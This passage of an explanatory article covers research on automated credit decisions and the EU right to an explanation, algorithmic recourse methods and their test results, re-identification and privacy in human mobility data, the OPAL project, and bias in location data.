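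The EU's highest court largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, which supports the 2018 paper's view of published code. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

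This is in substance a right to an explanation, but it covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. A credit agency can't easily avoid it by leaving the final decision to a lender. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank may still fall outside the rule if its staff genuinely weigh the score against other evidence.

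The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in this respect, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). However, the right will probably have a limited effect beside the GDPR's, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

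It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, came into force and postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules, in Chapter III, include those that define a high-risk system. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amendment did not change its date. So the right formally applies, but it refers to a category whose definition does not apply yet. For now, the GDPR gives a rejected borrower a stronger legal basis for seeking an explanation.

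### Learning what each action costs

An explanation of a refusal does not necessarily tell a person how to change the outcome. Algorithmic recourse is a set of actions that would let them overturn an unfavourable automated decision. Giovanni De Toni has studied it in a series of papers with Lepri, Andrea Passerini of the University of Trento and others, and this research is the main technical continuation of the 2018 paper's work on transparency.

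Most recourse methods assume that an action is equally hard for everyone. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, imagine a program that advises a borrower to cut monthly spending when that money pays for treatment of a serious illness. The bank's data may not show this, so their method, PEAR, has users choose between plans and estimates from their choices how hard each action is for them.

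The cost of changing feature k from s<sub>k</sub> to s′<sub>k</sub> is

C = w<sub>k</sub> |s′<sub>k</sub> − s<sub>k</sub>| + Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>jk</sub> s<sub>j</sub>.

The weight w<sub>k</sub> represents how hard the user finds it to change that feature. The sum covers other features that make the change easier or harder, so the shortest plan is not always the easiest. In an invented example, a pay rise takes a user 5 units of effort without a degree and 2 with one, and the degree itself takes 2. Getting the degree and then the rise takes 4 units, which is less than the rise alone.

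PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights and refines it in rounds:

1. The program searches for plans that would reverse the decision and looks for cheap ones under its current estimate.
2. It shows the user two to four of them, selected so that the user's favourite is likely to be a good plan.
3. The user picks one, and the program updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. It assumes that people usually prefer cheaper plans but sometimes choose inconsistently.
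4. The next question starts from the situation the user would be in after the first step of the chosen plan.

After ten rounds the program computes a final plan. De Toni and colleagues tested this on two public data sets, one for predicting income (Adult) and one for credit. For each they took 300 people with an unfavourable decision, and another 300 from the quarter with the lowest scores. The table compares PEAR with FARE, the team's earlier method, and CSCF, a competing method. It shows the share of people for whom each method found a successful plan, and the average cost.

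| | PEAR | FARE | CSCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all | 100%, 147 | 90%, 286 | 78%, 154 |
| Income, lowest scores | 99%, 301 | 71%, 439 | 25%, 383 |
| Credit, all | 89%, 100 | 86%, 162 | 57%, 101 |
| Credit, lowest scores | 58%, 262 | 47%, 319 | 13%, 191 |

PEAR's plans cost 18 to 49% less than FARE's. CSCF's plans sometimes cost about the same as PEAR's or less, but CSCF failed for many more people, and its averages presumably leave those people out. De Toni and colleagues write that PEAR's plans are "at least 50% cheaper" than plans that ignore preferences, but the table does not support this. The figure seems to refer to the avoidable cost, which is the gap between the cost of a plan based on average preferences and that of the user's ideal plan. Asking ten questions closed 55 to 91% of that gap.

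However, De Toni and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, not real people. They generated each user's weights at random and drew the links between costs by hand. Removing all the links raised the average cost from 147 to 173 on the income data and from 100 to 107 on the credit data, so the method does not depend heavily on the links being correct. They warn that the starting distribution may fit less-represented groups badly, and that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute might receive plans of different cost. A lender could therefore approve two groups at equal rates and still make it harder for one of them to reverse a refusal.

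### Advice that expires

A degree takes years, and the advice to get one may be out of date by the time the borrower finishes. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, studied this problem assuming that the bank's model stays fixed and only the world changes. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 50 or more. An applicant has 45, and the bank advises her to take a course worth 5 points. The course lasts three years, during which rising prices lower her score by a point a year. She finishes with 47, and the bank refuses her again. Asking for new advice doesn't solve the problem, because following it also takes time.

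De Toni and colleagues model each feature as a function of earlier and current features plus random noise. They prove that advice tailored to one individual cannot be guaranteed optimal for a later date unless the noise has zero variance, which would make the future fully predictable. They also prove that advice based on people in a similar position stays optimal if the statistical pattern of the data is stable, but a trend such as inflation can make it fail. A safety margin helps only for a while, because any fixed margin is too small for some combination of trend and delay. If the bank had told the applicant to gain 7 points, for example, she would have finished with 49.

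Their method, T-SAR, replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. The program samples many possible versions of the applicant's situation on the date she expects to finish. It then finds the version in which the plan does worst, adjusts the plan for it, and repeats the process while trying to limit the effort the plan requires of her.

The team tested T-SAR on three data sets, adding artificial trends because the originals had none. All the methods used a causal model learned from the first 50 time steps. The table shows how often the advice worked at later steps. For each entry, "best other" is the method without a forecast that did best.

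| Data set | Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | T-SAR | 82% | 89% | 72% |
| Loan | Best other | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| COMPAS | T-SAR | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| COMPAS | Best other | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| Adult | T-SAR | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Adult | Best other | 99% | 97% | 97% |

T-SAR had a large advantage only on the loan data, and even there its results at step 100 varied widely between runs. Applicants in that data set could change their income or savings, and the trend affected income. Only T-SAR's plans included raising income. On COMPAS, T-SAR fell behind by step 100 because its forecast underestimated the trend. It beat all the other methods when given a perfect forecast, which no lender will have.

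Researchers do not yet know how quickly real advice goes out of date. To find out, they would need records of the same people reapplying over several years, and the banks that hold such records rarely share them. Real lenders also retrain their models, which could make advice fail sooner.

Recourse also brings back the problem of gaming, because people learn which variables to change. De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that scores applicants by the number of books their family owns. Buying 1,000 books would raise an applicant's score without improving their abilities, so De Toni and colleagues argue that advice should aim to improve the real outcome as well as the score.

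A lender could also deal with the passage of time by promising to honour its advice for, say, three years. The borrower would then not need a forecast, and the lender would bear the risk that conditions change. Neither recourse paper discusses such a promise, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles customers to an explanation of a past decision without guaranteeing the outcome of the next one.

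## Privacy and unequal coverage in human mobility data

Much of the lab's research uses human mobility data, which are records from phones, apps or payment cards of where people were and when. Before sharing such records, a company usually deletes the names and phone numbers or replaces them with random codes. Privacy researchers call this pseudonymisation. It doesn't make people anonymous, because hardly any two people move around in exactly the same way.

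### Why removing names is not enough

In the classic 2013 study, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and coauthors analyzed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with locations recorded by hour and nearest antenna. They drew a few random points from a person's record, each a place and a time, and checked whether anyone else had been at all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the people. So a colleague who knows where someone was on four occasions could probably find that person's record and read the rest of it, including where they sleep and which clinic they visit. Making the places and times less precise helps only marginally and limits what researchers can do with the data, according to *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018).

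*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found individuals even easier to single out in published records of 100,000 people in Japan, after working out the real places and dates behind the records. One point singled out about 13% of people, two points about 97%, and three nearly everyone. The data set's smaller size probably explains little of the difference, since Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) report in their review *Anonymization* that uniqueness falls only slowly as a location data set grows.

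A snoop who has singled out a record still needs some outside knowledge of its owner to name them, and has to know that the person is in the data. Journalists have shown that a little knowledge can be enough. Data brokers gave a group of European news organisations free samples containing 278 million coordinates from 2.6 million phones in Belgium, without names or phone numbers, as NL Times reported in *Location data of high-ranking EU officials for sale online* (2025). L'Echo used the data to identify at least five people who work or have worked for the EU, three of them high-ranking officials, according to The Brussels Times' *Smartphone data on sale tracks EU officials, investigation shows*.

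A company could also delete the random codes, so that nothing links a person's trips to each other. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) describes a way to reconnect the trips using only assumptions about the daily habits of city residents. Once the trips were reconnected, four random points were enough to re-identify a significant share of people's trips in data from Berlin and Beijing.

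### What people charge for their location

If companies can't make the data anonymous, they could at least let people decide who gets it and at what price. Lepri and others studied those prices in the Mobile Territorial Lab in Trento, which Telecom Italia created with Telefónica, the MIT Media Lab, the Institute for Data Driven Design and Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Fondazione Bruno Kessler now lists the project as closed. From November 2012, more than 100 volunteers from young families carried a phone that recorded their calls, locations, apps and photo-taking in exchange for monthly credit for calls and data. They could require the researchers to delete their records.

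For *Money Walks* (2014), Staiano, Oliver and colleagues asked 60 of these volunteers to put prices on their data every day for six weeks in late 2013. Lepri is an author, although Telefónica led the study, according to the University of Trento. Each daily survey listed up to four facts about the participant's previous day, one each about calls, location, apps and photos. A fact could be a single event, such as being in a certain street at 23:56, or a summary, such as the number of places visited. Participants could name a price for each fact or refuse to sell it.

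The lowest bidder won each auction and received the second-lowest bid. This design is meant to make honest bidding the best strategy. Suppose a woman would sell a fact for €3 or more. If she bids €5 and the lowest other bid is €4, she misses the chance to sell for €4. If she bids €1 and the lowest other bid is €2, she has to sell for €2, which is less than the fact is worth to her. Bidding €3 avoids both mistakes.

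The team ran 36 auctions in the first three weeks and 560 in the last three. In total, 29 participants won €262 in vouchers. At the end, the team also asked participants to name a price for all their data from the six weeks, in anonymised or aggregated form.

| | Median daily bid | Average share of refusals | Median price for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | €3 | 17.7% | €22.50 |
| Calls | €2 | 5.0% | €15 |
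| Apps | €2 | 7.6% | €20 |
| Photos | €1 | 9.3% | €5 |

People valued location data most by every measure. The mean price they asked for six weeks of it was €588, so a few must have asked for very large sums.

The ranking is more reliable than the prices. Honest bids should not depend on the chance of winning, but bids fell in every category once the auctions became more frequent. Participants said they made 61% of their lowest bids on calls because they wanted to win. All 60 had already agreed to carry a phone that tracked them, so the general public might well ask for more money.

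The participants also charged about the same for a precise place and time as for a count of the places they had visited. Only the precise place helps someone re-identify a record, so people may not be good at judging which data expose them. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people to protect themselves by setting a price. Still, the participants clearly wanted control. When Staiano and colleagues asked whom they would trust with their data, the participants trusted themselves far more than banks, phone companies or the government, and trusted insurers least.

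### Ways to share less

In *Ethical Machines*, the 2021 paper, Lepri and colleagues review several remedies. Differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on any one person. The usual definition is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

D and D′ are two data sets that differ in one person's records, M is a program that adds random noise to its answers, and S is any set of possible answers. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person. A standard method protects a count by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the count is off by 10 people on average, which hardly matters for a city but makes a count of eight villagers useless. Each further question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

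In federated learning, each organisation trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the model's parameters. The model may still memorise details of the data, so Lepri and colleagues suggest combining the method with differential privacy.

Other proposals give people control over their data. A personal data store lets a person add or remove data and suspend other people's access. In a data cooperative, which Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland proposed, members pool personal data for their common benefit. The members own the cooperative, which has a legal duty to act in their interest, much like a credit union. Lepri and colleagues give no example of a data cooperative in operation. A cooperative would also have data only on the people who join, and they may live and travel differently from those who don't.

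### One query through OPAL

Open Algorithms (OPAL), the project in the 2018 paper, sends questions to the data. Data-Pop Alliance, Imperial College London, the MIT Media Lab, the phone company Orange and the World Economic Forum led the project. Before OPAL, outside researchers mostly obtained phone records through private agreements or one-off competitions, like the one in London that led to the lab's crime research.

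De Montjoye and colleagues illustrate systems of this type with a national statistics office that wants to know how many people travelled from city A to city B in a given week. Someone first writes a program that can answer the question. Experts, public institutions and representatives of the people affected check it for bias and unintended side effects. If they approve it, they sign it digitally, and it becomes a template others can use.

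The office sends its query to the phone company, which may refuse it. If the company agrees, the program runs behind the company's firewall on records without names and counts the people who went from A to B. The company can then suppress counts based on too few people, round the number or add noise. It can also check whether this query and the office's earlier ones would together expose someone. The office then receives a single number, such as 3,159.

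For later audits, Lepri and colleagues suggest that the office compute a cryptographic hash of its query and that the company compute one of its answer. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Both hashes go into a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to rewrite. An auditor who obtains the query can recompute its hash and check it against the log. The log can't show that the answer was correct or that the query was a good one.

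Lepri and colleagues admit that an approved program may not give a good answer, because the answer also depends on the data, and that OPAL does not correct bias in the data. The 3,159 travellers are customers of one phone company, so they don't include people without phones. The company's own marketing department can still use the same records without asking any panel.

### How answers can leak

A system that answers questions about a dataset without releasing the data can still reveal information about individuals. For example, a user could ask how many residents of a district travelled to city B last week, then repeat the question but leave out a small area where a farmer is the only resident. If the answers are 412 and 411, the farmer made the trip. A rule against small counts would allow both answers because both numbers are large.

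Gadotti and colleagues call this a differencing attack. They report that researchers examined 35 American states' online systems for querying health data and found nine vulnerable to it. Adding noise helps, but researchers broke earlier versions of Diffix, a commercial system that uses several layers of noise. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that someone who gets fairly accurate answers to enough questions about arbitrary groups of people can reconstruct almost the whole data set. A company could try to check each query against all the previous ones, but this is computationally infeasible for some kinds of query, and refusing a query can itself reveal information.

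OPAL's approved templates should block many of these attacks, which often need strange queries that a panel would not approve. But the farmer's case needs only an ordinary template that lets users choose the area. In 2018 de Montjoye and colleagues judged the risk moderate if a system has several layers of defence. The 2024 review, which de Montjoye also coauthored, recommends formal guarantees and testing against attacks before a system is used. That seems the better standard, since designers often don't foresee successful attacks.

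### What became of the project

The pilots in Senegal and Colombia began in mid-2017 with €1.5 million in core funding from the French development agency, according to The Innovator. Each involved the national statistics office and a large phone company. SDSN TReNDS's *Participatory Design of Data-Projects* describes a plan for a first version by the end of 2017 and a second by mid-2018, when the pilot phase would end. According to the 2018 paper, OPAL was expected to reach two more countries by the end of that year. When Data-Pop Alliance later announced a grant for a successor project, it mentioned the pilots but gave no results.

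The expansion came late and took a different form. In early 2020 OPAL's founders asked Flowminder, a foundation that analyses phone data for humanitarian purposes, to lead the work with phone companies. In May 2021 Flowminder was still setting up the programme in Haiti and one West African country (Flowminder, 2021). In July 2023 it announced a dashboard for Haiti, with data from the phone company Digicel. The supply of records stopped in June 2025 but has resumed, according to Flowminder's *Haiti, we're back!*. Monthly estimates now run to February 2026, with a gap from June to October 2025. The current funding lasts twelve months.

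The Haitian service is useful for planning before a hurricane, but it differs from the system in the 2018 paper. It publishes precomputed monthly figures, which give an attacker fewer opportunities than a system that accepts queries. Flowminder also writes that phone records go to "our servers". Unless those servers are on Digicel's premises, the raw data leave the company, which OPAL was designed to prevent.

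In Senegal, Data-Pop Alliance is developing OPAL for Humanitarian Action, which is meant to help the authorities respond to floods. Data-Pop Alliance first planned a basic version by the end of 2024 and then, with a $350,000 grant, aimed for the next rainy season. Development of OPAL continues, but there is little evidence that it works as a question-and-answer service for governments.

### Who is missing from the data

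Better privacy does not help people whose movements are missing from the data, which matters especially in studies of poverty. In a study with the World Bank, Lorenzo Lucchini, Lepri and coauthors used phone locations and census data to compare rich and poor neighbourhoods in six middle-income countries between March and December 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, city residents from poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to isolate themselves, move to the countryside or stop commuting, and the gap lasted throughout the period. The findings could help a government decide which districts need aid, but they cover only people with phones that report a location, and the poorest residents are the least likely to own one.

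People included in mobility data may still contribute little to it. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) counted how many location points each smartphone user in ten large American cities produced in April 2019. In New York, 20% of users produced about 60% of the points. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.54 for data and 0.55 for income there. Data were more unequal than income in Philadelphia, where the index was 0.60 for data and 0.53 for income. The true inequality is probably greater, because the team excluded users with fewer than about one point a day.

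The team linked each user to a home census tract and trained a model to predict the tract's typical data production from its demographics. In New York, a high share of black residents lowered the prediction by up to 13% relative to the median tract, and high poverty had a similar effect. These figures are for neighbourhoods, so they can't establish that poor or black individuals produce less data, though that is a plausible reading.

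The pattern also changes from city to city. A high share of black residents lowered the prediction by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. A high share of graduates lowered it in New York and raised it in the other nine cities. Models trained on one city often did badly in another, and pooling nine cities barely helped. Den Nijs and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can build a universal correction. The lab had the same difficulty in its study of crime in four cities.

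### Closing gaps without knowing who is who

Gaps in the data can make a model work better for some people than for others. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, audited a model that predicts which shops and other places people will visit next. It used the movements of 4.9 million phone users in Texas in early 2021. The model listed 20 places for each person, and the researchers counted it as correct if the person visited at least one of them within a week.

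The data did not include anyone's race, so the team used the census to estimate the model's accuracy for each group. In an invented example, two areas have 100 users each. The model is right for 40% of users in the first area, where 80% are white and the rest black, and for 30% in the second, where 80% are black and the rest white. The estimated accuracy is 38% for white users and 32% for black users. The real estimates for Texas were 39.0% for white users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for black users.

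This method assumes that the model works equally well for everyone in the same area, so it misses any gap between neighbours. When the team used counties instead of the much smaller postcode areas, the differences shrank, which suggests that data on individuals might show larger ones.

Correcting such gaps is harder than estimating them. To collect more data from a group that a model works poorly for, a company has to know who belongs to that group, and privacy rules are meant to keep companies from having this information. The company could try to infer race from people's movements, but den Nijs and colleagues oppose inferring demographic traits this way because it threatens privacy.

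Kumar and colleagues do something close to it. Their program sorts users into four clusters by how they move and pushes the sizes of the clusters towards the census shares of the four groups. It then treats the clusters as stand-ins for the groups. When it adds people to the training data, it gives each cluster a weight proportional to

[z × (x + 1)]<sup>−β</sup>,

where z is the model's current accuracy for the cluster and x is the number of its members already in the training data. If β is 0, all users have the same chance of selection. At 100, the value in the main test, the program almost always picks from the cluster with the lowest product of accuracy and numbers.

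In Tarrant County, Texas, this reduced the sum of the accuracy differences between all pairs of clusters by 37%, from 25.2 to 15.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 47.4% for the "Asian" cluster and from 46.4% to 48.1% for the "black" cluster, while it fell by 0.3 points for the "white" cluster. Overall accuracy did not fall. With a second, weaker model, the sum fell by only about 8%.

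So the method works on the clusters, but it is doubtful that the clusters are racial groups. A cluster is labelled "Asian" because it is the smallest, and nobody checked whether its members are Asian. Kumar and colleagues find it reassuring that the white and Hispanic clusters again ranked first and second, as in the state-wide audit. But the Asian and black groups swapped ranks, and the model might do badly on small clusters because it was trained on less data from them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can't replace real demographic data and suggest checking them against surveys.

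If the clusters matched race closely, the program could be used to guess people's race from their movements, and the privacy objection would fully apply. If they don't, the program may not narrow the racial gap. A company could avoid both problems by asking a sample of users to state their race voluntarily, keeping the answers on its own server, and publishing only the model's accuracy for each group. OPAL's procedure would suit such an audit well. The sample would have to include people who produce little data, who are probably the hardest to recruit.
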